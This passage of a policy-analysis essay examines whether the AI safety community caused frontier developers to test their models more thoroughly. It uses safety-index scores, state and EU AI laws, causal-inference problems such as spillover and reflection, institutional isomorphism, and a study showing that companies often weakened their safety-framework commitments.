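It would also be better to record which laws apply to each developer than where it has its headquarters. The EU's Code binds OpenAI and Mistral because both signed it, and the RAISE Act applies to frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating" in New York, wherever the developer is based. But coverage also depends on size. The Californian legislature wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier. Three business groups objected that small developers can build risky models too, citing DeepSeek, according to the California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025). A size threshold will tend to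 cover the richest developers and those nearest the frontier, which have reasons to test besides the law.

### Variation within one jurisdiction

If jurisdiction explained everything, developers in the same country would get similar grades. In the July 2026 index they did not:

| Home | Overall scores | Average |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Anthropic 2.66, OpenAI 2.28, Google DeepMind 2.01, Meta 1.32, xAI 0.65 | 1.78 |
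| China | Z.ai 0.88, Alibaba 0.87, DeepSeek 0.47 | 0.74 |
| France | Mistral 0.33 | 0.33 |

xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral, one company from each region, failed. The range among the American companies (2.01 points) is almost twice the gap between the American and Chinese averages (1.04 points), and xAI scored below two Chinese developers. About 53 percent of the variance in the nine scores lies between countries and 47 percent within them. The 53 percent is a generous upper limit on what home country explains, because it includes everything peculiar to Mistral as an effect of being French.

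Mistral's last place also shows that a strict law is not enough to make a company careful. Mistral is based in the EU, which has the most demanding of these laws, and signed the whole Code, yet it scored below Meta, which refused to sign. The European law may still have an effect, since the institute's evidence ends two months before the Commission could enforce the rules, and Mistral might have done even less without them. Because Mistral is the only European company in the index, the effect of being European can't be separated from the effects of the company's other characteristics.

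Jurisdiction looks much more important in the index's risk assessment section, which comes closest to measuring thoroughness. All five American companies scored above an F, and the other four developers all got an F. Across all nine developers, the gap between the strongly and weakly tied groups was 1.97 points. Among the American companies, the two weakly tied ones, Meta with a D+ (1.3) and xAI with a D− (0.7), average 1.0. The three strongly tied ones average 2.3, so the gap shrinks by about a third, to 1.3 points.

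The remaining 1.3 points don't isolate the effect of ties, because they rest on two weakly tied companies that also differ from the other three in their leaders' beliefs and release mode. The index includes no strongly tied developer from China or Europe, so there is no corresponding estimate for either. The same lack of overlap occurs with open weights.

The grades may also depend on the law. The Future of Life Institute says the Chinese developers' ratings largely reflect China's regulatory environment rather than the companies' own leadership on safety. If reviewers gave companies credit for rules they have to obey, differences in grades partly reflect differences in regulation.

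### The safety community's part in the laws

The record is clearest for SB 53. In California, a bill's sponsors are the outside groups that bring it to a legislator or campaign for it. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025) lists three sponsors: Economic Security California Action, Encode and the Secure AI Project. The Secure AI Project belongs to the safety community even on a narrow definition. Encode, a youth-led group that campaigns for ethical regulation of AI, fits the broad definition better. The analysis also lists almost fifty supporters, including the Future of Life Institute, Redwood Research, the AI Futures Project and the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, as well as trade unions, a children's charity and the California Democratic Party.

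Some of the same people also help assess the companies being compared. The Future of Life Institute supported the bill and publishes the index, and Encode's founder is on the panel that grades the companies. They may well grade fairly, but it wouldn't be surprising if the index and the law reflected the same priorities.

The community also influenced SB 53 less directly, through the frameworks that companies had already published. According to the bill's findings, major developers had already made such frameworks an industry best practice, but not all of them reported consistently enough. The Secure AI Project and its allies told legislators that the bill's requirements were "minimal compared to what companies are already voluntarily doing". Anthropic, which supported the bill, wrote that SB 53 would formalise practices that Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft already followed.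 Since METR had proposed the frameworks, a weakly tied company that publishes one because of SB 53 is following the community's idea even if it has never spoken to METR.

Members of the safety community helped draft the Code of Practice, so they had a direct part in deciding what counts as adequate testing in Europe. A panel of 13 independent experts drafted the code, according to the World Internet Conference (2025). In a statement published with the safety chapter on a site that the Future of Life Institute runs, its chairs and vice-chairs say that the Commission appointed them to lead the drafting and that they had experience in industry, academia and policymaking. They included Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who signed the 2023 statement on extinction risk, and Markus Anderljung of the Centre for the Governance of AI. They didn't have full control, because the drafting process took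 in comments from many sides and the Commission had to approve the result.

The British summit process produced the Seoul commitments, which aren't law but prepared the way for it. The evidence here is mostly the order of events. According to METR, the first safety framework appeared in September 2023, the same year as METR's own proposal and eight months before the Seoul summit. According to *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026), a study of how companies revise these frameworks, the British government also set out which safety processes a framework should contain, and the EU's Code and SB 53 have since given the frameworks legal force.

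This sequence fits the view that the community's idea reached law through the summit, but it doesn't show that British officials got the idea from METR. They could have taken it from Anthropic's published policy, although Anthropic had credited METR's proposal. Drafts and correspondence from before the summit would be much better evidence.

### The case that governments acted for their own reasons

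In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, a stronger bill than SB 53. SB 1047 would have required safety protocols before training, a way to shut models down, outside audits and a new state board. Newsom agreed the matter was urgent but wanted rules based on empirical evidence. He then set up a working group led by Fei-Fei Li, Jennifer Tour Chayes and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, and legislators presented SB 53 as carrying out its recommendations. On this account, SB 53 came from the governor and a group of academics, and its sponsors adapted to what he would sign. The Senate passed an early version 37 to 0, which suggests it appealed well beyond people who worry about extinction.

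Industry also influenced the laws. Before SB 53 passed, legislators dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030, raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) reports that New York dropped its audit requirement after months of negotiations heavily influenced by industry. Governor Kathy Hochul gave a different reason for rewriting the law. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes her objection that the original bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity".

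All of this shows that the community didn't get everything it wanted, but it may still have made a difference. Newsom could refuse a bill, but the sponsors supplied the next one, and the duty to publish a framework survived every amendment. The working group's report is better evidence for the opposing view, because it might have led to a transparency law even if the Secure AI Project had never existed.

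The opposing view is more convincing about the existence of the European rules than about their content. The AI Act already imposed duties on developers of powerful models, and the Code's drafters only specified how to meet them. Without the safety community, the EU would probably still have had some law on general-purpose AI. It is less likely that the Code would have named uplift trials, a method most regulators had no reason to know about.

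### What adjusting for regulation removes

Law is a confounder if governments passed it for their own reasons and it happens to cover strongly tied developers more often. To the extent that the community brought it about, it is also a mediator. The diagram needs both possibilities:

- safety community → ties → testing
- safety community → law → testing
- governments' own reasons → law
- home jurisdiction → ties
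- home jurisdiction → law

Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that a developer with weak ties to the safety community and no relevant law to follow scores 20 out of 100 for thoroughness. Strong ties add 20 points, and a law requiring tests adds 15. The law covers every developer with strong ties but only a third of those with weak ties.

| Comparison | Strongly tied | Weakly tied | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
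| All developers | 20 + 20 + 15 = 55 | 20 + 15/3 = 25 | 30 |
| Only developers under the law | 55 | 20 + 15 = 35 | 20 |

Adjusting for law lowers the gap by 10 points. If governments would have passed the same law anyway, those 10 points were bias and the adjusted gap is correct. But suppose the law exists only because of the safety community. Without the community, the strongly tied developers would have neither their ties nor the law, and would score 20 instead of 55. The community's effect on them is then 35 points, but the adjusted gap is only 20.

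The unadjusted comparison also falls short of the full 35 points. It gives 30, because the law raised the weakly tied developers' average by 5 points. A law that covered everyone equally would add 15 points to both groups and leave the gap unchanged, no matter how much the community had done to bring the law about.

Between these extremes, let p be the chance that governments would have passed an equivalent law without the community. Its expected effect on the strongly tied developers is

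20 + 15 × (1 − p)

which is 27.5 points if p is one half. The lists of sponsors and drafters show that the community took part, and that is a reason to think p is below 1, but they don't say how far below. The community may also have only brought a law forward. If the same law would have come three years later anyway, the community deserves credit for the extra 15 points during those three years and not afterwards.

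Estimating only the effect of a developer's own ties is easier. The analyst should generally adjust for law, since one company's adviser or evaluation contract rarely changes a statute. Anthropic may be an exception. If its ties to the safety community led it to support SB 53, those ties affected testing at other companies through the law.

The 15 points are probably too generous for the current American laws. Disclosure rules mostly formalised what the leading companies already did, and they still let companies weaken their commitments. SB 53 allows a developer to change its framework as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. Zhu traced 710 commitments through twelve pairs of successive framework versions, some of them older than the law, and found that 75 percent of the material changes weakened or removed a commitment. Anthropic had argued that without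 SB 53 competition might tempt companies to cut back their safety programmes, and the law may have slowed such cuts, though it doesn't forbid them.

The European testing duty could have a larger effect, but it covers developers with both strong and weak ties to the safety community, so it may raise both groups without changing the gap between them much.

Comparing models released before August 2025, when none of these Western laws applied, would help reduce the problem. OpenAI's o3 and xAI's Grok 4 would make a good pair because both are hosted American models, they had almost the same score on Epoch AI's index, and they came out within a few months of each other. Their developers may still have been preparing for rules they expected, because the Code's drafters had been working since the autumn of 2024 and the institute noticed companies updating their frameworks as legal deadlines approached.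 But no regulator could yet have required the tests, so a difference between the two models would be hard to attribute to the law.

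## The missing untreated group

Comparing strongly and weakly tied developers would show only what the ties add, even if the developers had the same founder beliefs, release mode, capability and legal duties. Measuring the safety community's total effect would also require developers that the community had never influenced. These are hard to find because the community's work reaches companies that have no ties to it.

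### Interference between developers

A comparison of treated and untreated groups normally assumes no interference. *Identification and Estimation of Spillover Effects in Randomized Experiments* (2017) explains that interference occurs when one unit's outcome can depend on which treatment other units receive. Even Snow's cholera study didn't fully meet the assumption, since someone who fell ill from Southwark and Vauxhall's water could infect a neighbour who drank Lambeth's. Such infections would have made the polluted water look less harmful than it was.

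Vaccine researchers face this problem because vaccinating one person can also protect the people around them. *Designs for Vaccine Studies* (Halloran, 2024) describes a solution that uses two populations. Some people in population A get the vaccine, and nobody in population B does. The difference between unvaccinated people in A and people in B is the indirect effect of the vaccination programme. The difference between vaccinated people in A and people in B is its total effect, and the difference between everyone in A and everyone in B is its overall effect. Comparing vaccinated and unvaccinated people within A misses any protection the two groups share.

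All of today's AI developers belong to the same industry, which developed alongside a safety community. There is no second AI industry that grew up without one to compare them with.

### How the community reaches developers without ties

DeepSeek and Alibaba never signed the Seoul commitments, but they did sign a similar set of Chinese AI safety commitments, which includes red-teaming for severe threats and openness about what frontier models can do. Seventeen Chinese companies signed it in December 2024, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent, according to AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (Singer, 2025) found that some of the wording was identical to the Seoul text and concluded that Seoul had probably inspired it directly. The influence was only partial, because the Chinese version lacks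 Seoul's focus on red lines and on what a company will do when it reaches one.

Summits also bring weakly tied developers together with the safety community. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit confirmed governments and organisations*, the guest list for the 2023 meeting at Bletchley Park, includes Alibaba and Tencent as well as Apollo Research and Conjecture, two organisations that work on AI safety. DeepSeek isn't on the list. According to Singer, the people who drew up the Seoul summit commitments approached Chinese companies beforehand, so some that didn't sign probably knew what was in them. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025) reports that Chinese institutions launched an association at the 2025 Paris summit and presented it as China's counterpart to an AI safety institute.

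Published tests spread more widely, since a company can use them without meeting anyone. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek reported its model's results on six public safety benchmarks, some of which came from the safety community. One consists of data that Anthropic collected while red-teaming its own models, and another, HarmBench, comes from a group that included researchers at the Center for AI Safety. DeepSeek also wrote 1,120 test questions on subjects that included terrorism, drugs and cybercrime. But these tests mostly measure whether a model gives unsafe answers, not what it could do if it didn't refuse, which matters most here.

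Outsiders can also test or rate a developer that never asked them to. CAISI evaluated DeepSeek's V3.1 in 2025 and reported on V4 Pro a year later. When UK AISI and CAISI tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 in July 2026, they found that its safeguards didn't stop it from attempting cyberattacks. Publishing that result gave Moonshot a reason to strengthen its safeguards, whether or not it had ties to the safety community.

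The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) lists eight developers' tests side by side. Staff at DeepSeek or Alibaba can read that Anthropic developed long virology tasks with SecureBio, and see how their own company's entry compares.

Other channels probably have less effect on these two companies. The Frontier Model Forum lists frameworks from six members, all American, although anyone can read its reports on how members set thresholds. The *International AI Safety Report* by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) had a Chinese nominee on its advisory panel and a writer from Concordia, but its industry reviewers included no Chinese developer. Laws that the community helped shape can apply to foreign companies, but most took effect recently. People who change jobs take their methods with them, but most people with experience in the community work in the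 United States or Britain.

Contact with the community's ideas doesn't prove that those ideas changed anything. Sending someone to Bletchley is weak evidence of influence. Shared wording and borrowed benchmarks are stronger evidence, because the same material is unlikely to have appeared independently in DeepSeek's work or the Chinese commitments.

### The effect of a tie and the effect of the community

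Suppose every developer would score 30 out of 100 for thoroughness if the safety community didn't exist. The community raises the score of developers with ties by 20 points. Developers without ties read its papers, use its benchmarks and attend the same summits, which raises their scores by 12 points. To keep the example simple, there is no selection bias.

| | Without the community | With the community | Effect of the community |
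|---|---|---|---|
| Developers with ties | 30 | 50 | 20 |
| Developers without ties | 30 | 42 | 12 |
| Gap | 0 | 8 | |

An analyst can observe only the column of scores with the community. The analyst finds a gap of 8 points between the two groups and may conclude that the community had a modest effect on a few companies, although it changed every company's score by at least 12 points.

The 8 points correctly measure the narrower effect of having a tie when the community already exists, which is what a funder should consider when deciding whether to place one more adviser at a company. Someone asking whether the whole field was worth building should consider the effect of the community's existence, which is 20 points for developers with ties and 12 for the others. If three of nine developers have ties, that effect averages (3 × 20 + 6 × 12)/9 = 14.7 points.

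Without spillover, developers could learn about the community's methods only through ties, and a tie might add the full 20 points. It adds 8 here because the company would have picked up the other 12 anyway. *Causal Estimands for Analyses of Averted and Avertible Outcomes* shows that the total effect of a vaccination programme can likewise be split in two ways, depending on whether one measures the vaccine's direct effect with or without the programme in place.

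Spillover can also make the community look less effective as it succeeds. If the community's influence raised the gain among developers without ties from 12 points to 18, the gap between them and developers with ties would shrink from 8 points to 2, even though the community had done more good.

*Worms* (Miguel and Kremer, 2004) found a similar problem in studies of deworming drugs. Treating one child reduces the spread of worms to others, so a study that randomly treats individuals can miss the benefit to untreated children. It can also underestimate the benefit to treated children, because it compares them with children who are healthier than they would be if no one had been treated. In the example above, an analyst would likewise credit the community with 8 points instead of 20 for developers with ties, and with nothing instead of 12 for the rest. *Worms* used a Kenyan project that phased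 in treatment by school, so it could compare whole schools. The equivalent for AI would be to compare whole industries, only some of which had a safety community.

Collecting more data on today's developers wouldn't help. The example can be written as

thoroughness = 30 + 12C + 8CT

where C is 1 if the community exists and T is 1 if the developer has a tie. Since C is 1 for every developer in the data, a regression can recover only

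thoroughness = 42 + 8T

and nothing in the data shows how much of the 42 comes from the community. Economists call this the missing intercept problem. Matthes, Nagasaka and Schwartzman (2025), in *Estimating the Missing Intercept*, address it by estimating common and individual effects together, with methods that can draw on changes over time as well as differences between units. For AI developers, that would require a period in which the community was absent or much weaker.

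Spillover can also be negative. *Missing intercept*, a set of lecture slides, describes an extreme case in which government spending has no effect on output in regions that receive a lot of it and lowers output in the others, so a comparison between regions makes spending look beneficial. Developers without ties might similarly cut their own testing because evaluators will test their models for free. If their testing score fell from 30 to 25 while the score of developers with ties stayed at 30, ties would appear to add 5 points, even though the community had made testing worse on average.

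### The reflection problem

Another obstacle is that developers may influence one another. Members of a group may behave alike because they affect one another or because they have similar traits and face similar circumstances. Manski (2006), in *Identification Problems in the Social Sciences and Life*, calls the difficulty of telling these explanations apart the reflection problem, and compares it to watching a person and a mirror image move together. Someone who knew nothing about optics couldn't tell whether the image caused the person's movements, the person caused the image's, or both responded to something else.

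According to Bengio and colleagues, twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025. The companies may have copied one another, or they may have responded separately to the deadline in the Seoul commitments or to new laws. The number of frameworks is consistent with both explanations.

A simple version of Manski's model shows why. Suppose each developer's thoroughness is the sum of its own reasons for testing and a fraction β of the group's average thoroughness. Then

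average = own reasons + β × average

so

average = own reasons / (1 − β)

If developers ignore one another (β = 0) and their own reasons to test are worth 40 points, the average is 40. If they give half weight to the group (β = 0.5) and their own reasons are worth only 20 points, the average is 20/(1 − 0.5), which is also 40. An outsider who sees only the average can't distinguish the two groups. But a law that added 5 points to every developer's own reasons would raise the average by 5 points in the first group and by 10 in the second, because each developer in the second group would also respond to the others' improvement.

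Shalizi and Thomas's argument was about hidden traits that lead similar people to form ties. Manski (1991) proved in *Identification of Endogenous Social Effects* that the reflection problem remains even when groups share no hidden traits. Measuring developers' reasons for testing helps only if those reasons are moderately related to the groups. If an analyst groups developers by country and the only measured reason is national law, law and group membership change together and their effects can't be separated. If the measured reason is founders' concern, and it averages the same in every country, the model predicts the same average thoroughness everywhere, so there is no variation in group behaviour to learn from.

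The analyst must also know which group each developer pays attention to, and Manski shows that the analyst can't infer this from behaviour alone. DeepSeek might watch Alibaba, OpenAI or both. If every frontier developer watches all the others, they form a single group with one average.

Manski mentions two other sources of evidence: experiments that randomly assign people to groups, and people's own statements about why they acted. Nobody can randomly assign AI developers to groups, so statements from the people who made the decisions are the more realistic option.

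### Possible control groups

The most obvious candidates for an untreated group are developers before 2023. METR had not yet proposed safety frameworks, the Seoul summit had not taken place, and none of the American or European laws existed. Comparing a company with its own past also holds constant its home country and, often, its founders. But its models were much weaker then, so a lack of testing in 2021 may mean only that there was little danger to find. Any increase in testing since then reflects better models, new laws and public attention as well as the community's influence.

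Developers weren't free of the community's influence before 2023 either, since OpenAI and Anthropic had already taken money from funders of AI safety work. A pre-2023 record would be most useful for the weakly tied developers, but three of the index's six, DeepSeek, xAI and Mistral, don't have one because they began in 2023.

Researchers can compare companies that signed the Seoul commitments with companies that didn't on the same date, when both have access to the same published research and face the same public concern about AI. This avoids comparing current models with weaker past ones, but the companies may still differ in capability. They differ in other ways too, because the best-known non-signatories are Chinese and often release open weights. Alibaba and DeepSeek also signed the Chinese commitments, so comparing them with Seoul signatories shows at most the effect of signing one document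 instead of a similar one.

Membership of this group also changes. MLex (2025) reported in February 2025 that a British government update had significantly increased the number of Chinese companies on the Seoul list, including MiniMax. Mistral and Z.ai both signed despite their weak ties to the safety community, so the comparison measures the effect of the commitments better than the effect of the community.

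Makers of biological AI models are the most interesting candidates. Many such models design proteins or predict how pathogens behave, and some could help someone create a dangerous organism. These models date from the same years as today's language models and raise some of the same fears about biological weapons, but most of their makers are universities with little connection to debates about frontier AI.

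Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* covers 1,196 models released since September 2024, including frontier language models. Only 2.3 percent reported an evaluation related to risk, and 3.2 percent had any documented safeguard. Among the frontier language models, 95 percent had safeguards, compared with only 1.4 percent of the others. Villalobos and Atanasov's earlier *Announcing expanded biology AI coverage* similarly reported in 2025 that fewer than 3 percent of more than 360 models had safeguards.

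The evaluation figures matter more here because safeguards aren't tests. Frontier language models account for 68 percent of the models with evaluations. Epoch AI's percentages imply that about 19 of roughly 22 frontier language models had an evaluation, compared with about 9 of the other 1,174 models, or 0.8 percent.

This is good evidence that developers don't automatically test a technology just because it could be dangerous, but much weaker evidence of what OpenAI or Google would have done without the safety community. A university group with a small model has less money, fewer users and less reputation to lose than a large AI company. The largest training runs for specialised biology models use about a hundredth of the computation of frontier AI training runs. A protein model also can't guide a novice through laboratory work, so some of the tests developed for chatbots don't apply to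 it.

The better-resourced biology developers would be a closer match, but they are the least isolated from safety concerns. The Arc Institute evaluated its genome model Evo 2 for risks and removed certain viral sequences from its training data. EvolutionaryScale filtered the data for the open version of its protein model ESM3. Villalobos and Atanasov note that the most capable models tend to have more safeguards. That could be because of the safety community's influence, the models' greater danger or their developers' larger budgets. Restricting the comparison to such models would make the two groups more alike but leave only a handful of developers, some of which the community may already have influenced.

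### Bounds instead of a single estimate

Without a clean control group, an analyst can work out the range of possible effects. Manski recommends starting with the data alone and adding assumptions one at a time. Each assumption narrows the range but gives people another reason to doubt the result, a trade-off he calls the law of decreasing credibility.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, for example, scored the frameworks of twelve companies. Anthropic's scored highest, at 34 percent, and the median was 18 percent. A framework that combined the best practices of all twelve would have scored 54 percent. The community's effect on Anthropic's score is 34 minus the score the framework would have had without the community, which is unknown.

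| Assumption added | Anthropic's score without the community | Effect of the community |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 to 100 | −66 to +34 |
| It would not have exceeded 54 | 0 to 54 | −20 to +34 |
| The community did not lower it | 0 to 34 | 0 to +34 |
| It would not have exceeded today's median | 0 to 18 | +16 to +34 |

Few people would dispute the first two assumptions, but only the last one rules out an effect of zero. It is supported by the fact that the median company could read METR's proposal and Anthropic's own policy, which might not have existed without the community. However, Anthropic's founders are unusually worried about catastrophe and might have written a better policy than the median company even if they had worked alone. The dispute is now about this one assumption, which is easier to investigate than whether the community mattered. These scores measure what companies promise,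 so applying the same method to testing would require other data.

For a comparison between groups, the biases from spillover and selection can be put into one equation:

effect of the community on strongly tied developers = observed gap + spillover − selection bias

Here, spillover is the community's effect on weakly tied developers, and selection bias is the gap that would exist between the groups without the community. In the invented example, the effect on strongly tied developers is 8 + 12 − 0 = 20 points. If selection bias is zero and spillover isn't negative, this effect is at least as large as the observed gap.

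In the Future of Life Institute's grades for risk assessment, the strongly tied developers average 1.97 points more than the weakly tied ones. The weakly tied developers average 0.33 and no grade is below zero, so spillover can't have raised their average by more than 0.33. If spillover isn't negative and selection bias is between 0 and 1 point, the community's effect on the strongly tied developers is between 1.97 + 0 − 1 = 0.97 and 1.97 + 0.33 − 0 = 2.30 points. For the effect to be zero, selection bias would have to be at least 1.97 points, meaning the strongly tied developers would have been that far ahead even if the community had never existed.

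An F is weaker evidence of limited spillover than it seems, because the grade can cover anything from no testing to a few tests that the graders thought inadequate. The safety community could have led DeepSeek to go from no testing to a few inadequate tests without changing its grade.

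## Three reasons organisations grow alike

By December 2025, twelve developers had published safety frameworks, and most of these documents share the same main parts. Organisations in one industry usually come to resemble one another, which sociologists call institutional isomorphism. It has several causes, and the safety community's influence may be one of them, although people often cite isomorphism as the alternative explanation to that influence.

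### Coercive, mimetic and normative pressure

The idea came partly from everyday observations. Walter Powell saw colourfully dressed students go into the bathrooms before job interviews and come out looking like businesspeople, according to Stanford Graduate School of Business' *Unlocking the “Iron Cage” of Corporate Conformity*. He and Paul DiMaggio asked what makes organisations conform in the same way. In *The iron cage revisited*, a reprint of their 1983 theoretical paper, DiMaggio and Powell (2000) argue that the state and the professions have replaced market competition as the main force behind bureaucracy. They describe three kinds of pressure to conform.

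Coercive pressure comes from anyone with power over an organisation, such as a government that can fine it or a customer that buys only from certified suppliers. Mimetic pressure comes from uncertainty, because managers who don't know what works tend to copy organisations that seem successful. Normative pressure comes mostly from professions, whose members learn the same standards in training and bring them to each employer.

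Each pressure leads to a different prediction about safety frameworks:

| Pressure | Who adopts one | When | With what content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coercive | Developers that a law covers, or that depend on a customer or government that wants a framework | Around the deadline | What the rule requires and little more |
| Mimetic | Developers unsure what to do, especially those similar to a prominent adopter | After that adopter publishes | Close to the adopter's, including its arbitrary choices |
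| Normative | Developers that employ members of the relevant profession | After hiring them, whatever rivals do | What the profession considers good practice, even if no rule requires it |

A change to Microsoft's framework is a small example of coercive pressure. Microsoft used to promise to discuss possible improvements every six months. In the 2026 version, it promises to do so at least every twelve months, which is also the minimum in the EU's Code of Practice. In its changelog, which Zhu quotes, Microsoft says it adjusted the timing "to align with regulatory obligations". Legal pressure can make developers more alike by leading them to lower their promises to the legal minimum.

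The pressures are harder to separate when people change jobs. Boxenbaum and Jonsson (2017), in *Isomorphism, Diffusion and Decoupling*, a review of four decades of research, describe a study in which a leading bank copied prestigious firms and firms from which it had recruited executives. If an AI developer hired managers from Anthropic and then wrote a framework similar to Anthropic's, it might be imitating Anthropic, or the managers might be applying standards they already held. Boxenbaum and Jonsson found little research on how the three pressures interact.

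They also point out that DiMaggio and Powell treated isomorphism as a possible result of practices spreading, while many later researchers mistakenly treated it as the cause. Saying that DeepSeek wrote a risk policy "because of isomorphism" therefore explains nothing without identifying the pressure and showing that it acted on DeepSeek.

### Need, legitimacy and unlikely adopters

Older studies of how practices spread make the predictions about timing more precise. Tolbert and Zucker (1983) examined when, between 1880 and 1935, American cities adopted civil service reform, which replaced political patronage with hiring on merit. The reform spread quickly among cities in states that required it and slowly elsewhere. Cities that adopted it before 1915 were mostly trying to solve particular administrative problems, so a city's characteristics helped predict whether it would adopt. Those characteristics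 later stopped predicting adoption because people had come to expect the reform of any well-run city.

If safety frameworks spread in the same way, developers with the most dangerous models should adopt them first, and the link between capability and adoption should then weaken. Naver and Cohere, whose models are far behind the frontier, seem to be later adopters of this kind. But city officials could see their own patronage problem, whereas an AI developer in 2023 had to be persuaded that future models might help someone build a weapon. If the safety community persuaded it, a developer that adopted a framework out of "need" was also responding to that community.

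Briscoe and Safford (2008) studied a more contentious practice, the extension of employee benefits to domestic partners, among Fortune 500 companies from 1990 to 2005. Adoption by companies known to resist activists persuaded others more than adoption by companies that often gave in to them. *Do women advance equity* (2016), a study of company leadership and LGBT-friendly policies, explains that when a resistant firm adopts a policy, other firms take it as a sign that the policy is no longer controversial. *Movement-Led Institutional Change* (2018), a case study of domestic-partner benefits, adds that the uncertainty decision makers face changes as a contentious practice spreads, which affects who can influence them.

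On this account, Anthropic's framework should do little to persuade a sceptical rival, since everyone expects Anthropic to have one. A framework from Mistral, whose chief executive dismisses warnings about extreme risk, should be much more persuasive. The safety community could therefore have a large effect by persuading one reluctant company. Developers that then copied that company would look like ordinary imitators, and an analyst who counted their ties to the community would find no sign of its influence.

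### Formal policy and actual practice

A company can adopt a policy without doing much of what it describes. In *Institutionalized Organizations*, another theoretical paper, Meyer and Rowan (1977) argue that organisations adopt structures that outsiders consider proper and then keep them separate from daily work, a practice they call decoupling. A No Smoking sign protects an employer from a charge of negligence whether or not anyone enforces it. Economic forecasts can reassure a company's investors even if nobody reads them.

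Meyer and Rowan predict that organisations in one industry will have similar formal structures but diverse practices, and that they will try to avoid close inspection. A study of American schools that Boxenbaum and Jonsson review fits the first prediction. It found more similarity at the higher levels of administration than at levels closer to teaching. AI developers' frameworks should likewise resemble one another more than their tests do. If so, counting frameworks will make developers with weak ties to the safety community look more like those with strong ties than they are.

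Decoupling need not be dishonest or permanent. Meyer and Rowan think that public displays of commitment can lead staff to make things work behind the scenes. Boxenbaum and Jonsson cite Edelman's finding that American employment equity laws made organisations change their formal structure first and their practice afterwards. Even if a developer wrote a framework for appearances, its safety staff could still cite it when they ask for money for tests.

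### Do the costly parts of a framework spread less?

If developers adopt frameworks mainly for legitimacy, they should be readiest to include the parts that cost them least. METR's comparison of twelve frameworks from December 2025 allows a rough test:

| Element | Frameworks that include it | Developers without it |
|---|---|---|
| Measures to prevent misuse after deployment | 12 | None |
| Accountability (internal or outside oversight) | 12 | None |
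| A plan for updating the policy | 12 | None |
| Security for model weights | 11 | Naver |
| Capability thresholds | 9 | Naver, Cohere, NVIDIA |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 | Magic, Cohere, NVIDIA |
| Timing and frequency of evaluations | 9 | Cohere, xAI, NVIDIA |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 | Naver, Cohere, Amazon, xAI |
| Drawing out full capabilities in evaluations | 7 | Magic, Naver, Cohere, xAI, NVIDIA |

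The last five elements, which either require serious testing or could stop a model from going ahead, appear in an average of 8.4 frameworks, compared with 11.75 for the other four. Accountability and updating take little effort to include, because METR counts stated intentions. Weight security is expensive, yet eleven frameworks include it. A plausible reason is that a developer loses money if someone steals its model, so it would pay for much of that security anyway. The prediction works better if "costly" refers only to costs beyond those a developer would accept for business reasons.

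The numbers are small. Five developers promise deployment measures without promising to draw out full capabilities, and none does the reverse. If either element were equally likely to be the missing one, the probability of all five falling on the same side would be 2 × (1/2)⁵, or about 6 percent. Even this figure overstates the evidence, because the comparison uses the most and least common of nine elements, picked after seeing the counts. The difference between thresholds (9) and full elicitation (7) rests on only Magic and xAI and could easily be chance. A better test would have engineers rank the elements by how burdensome they are before seeing the counts.

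METR's list also favours Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, because METR drew it up in 2024 from their frameworks. It is therefore no surprise that all three have every element. Later frameworks get no credit for anything new. NVIDIA's, for example, covers large-scale unlawful discrimination, which isn't one of the nine elements.

Even so, Meta, Microsoft and G42 also have all nine elements. G42 is the most interesting of the three because it trails the frontier and had help from SaferAI, whereas other trailing developers left out several elements. xAI has only six, despite its adviser from the safety community.

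How similar the frameworks are depends on what you measure. Boxenbaum and Jonsson describe a study of British public organisations that found widespread compliance with outside pressure but much less convergence on a common practice. The frameworks show a similar pattern. Most of the companies that promised frameworks at Seoul have published one, but those from Naver, Cohere and NVIDIA have no capability thresholds, although the Seoul text calls for signatories to define thresholds for intolerable risk.

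### What revisions reveal

Zhu's study, which found that 75 percent of material changes weakened or removed a commitment, also bears on decoupling. He collected every public version he could find of the twelve frameworks, along with each company's account of its revisions. For the seven developers with at least two labelled versions, he recorded whether each commitment was kept, strengthened, weakened, removed, relocated or added. He counted a change as material if it altered, for example, a commitment's scope, its threshold or how firmly it bound the company.

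The 75 percent is 230 of 306 material changes to existing commitments, with relocations counted as weakenings. It leaves out 173 new commitments, 57 of them in a single revision by Meta. Including them as material changes lowers the share of weakenings to 230 of 479, or 48 percent. The frameworks therefore gained commitments as well as losing them, though a count gives a minor addition the same weight as the loss of a major promise. In its first policy, Anthropic committed to pause scaling if its safety procedures fell behind. In the second, it promised instead to "act promptly to reduce interim risk", and Zhu found no mention of this change in Anthropic's account of the revision.

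Zhu's figures can also be split by ties:

| Developers | Material changes to existing commitments | Weakened, removed or relocated | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind | 188 | 156 | 83% |
| Meta, Microsoft, Naver, xAI | 118 | 74 | 63% |

The strongly tied developers probably started with stricter commitments, so they had more to weaken. Their changes therefore don't show that ties make companies abandon their promises. Convergence between the frameworks would produce the same pattern, with the strictest moving towards the rest. Zhu measured changes and not overall strictness, so his data can't confirm convergence.

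Companies were less open about weakening their commitments than about strengthening them. When they published an account of a revision, they did not clearly identify 70 percent of the weakenings, compared with 52 percent of the strengthenings. But if a vague mention counts as disclosure, the figures are nearly equal, at 33 and 30 percent. Companies apparently mentioned the area that had changed about as often in both cases, but were less likely to say plainly that a commitment had become weaker. xAI published no account of its revisions. These disclosure figures are the least certain part of the study, because language models did much of the coding and their codings differed most on what counted as an announcement.

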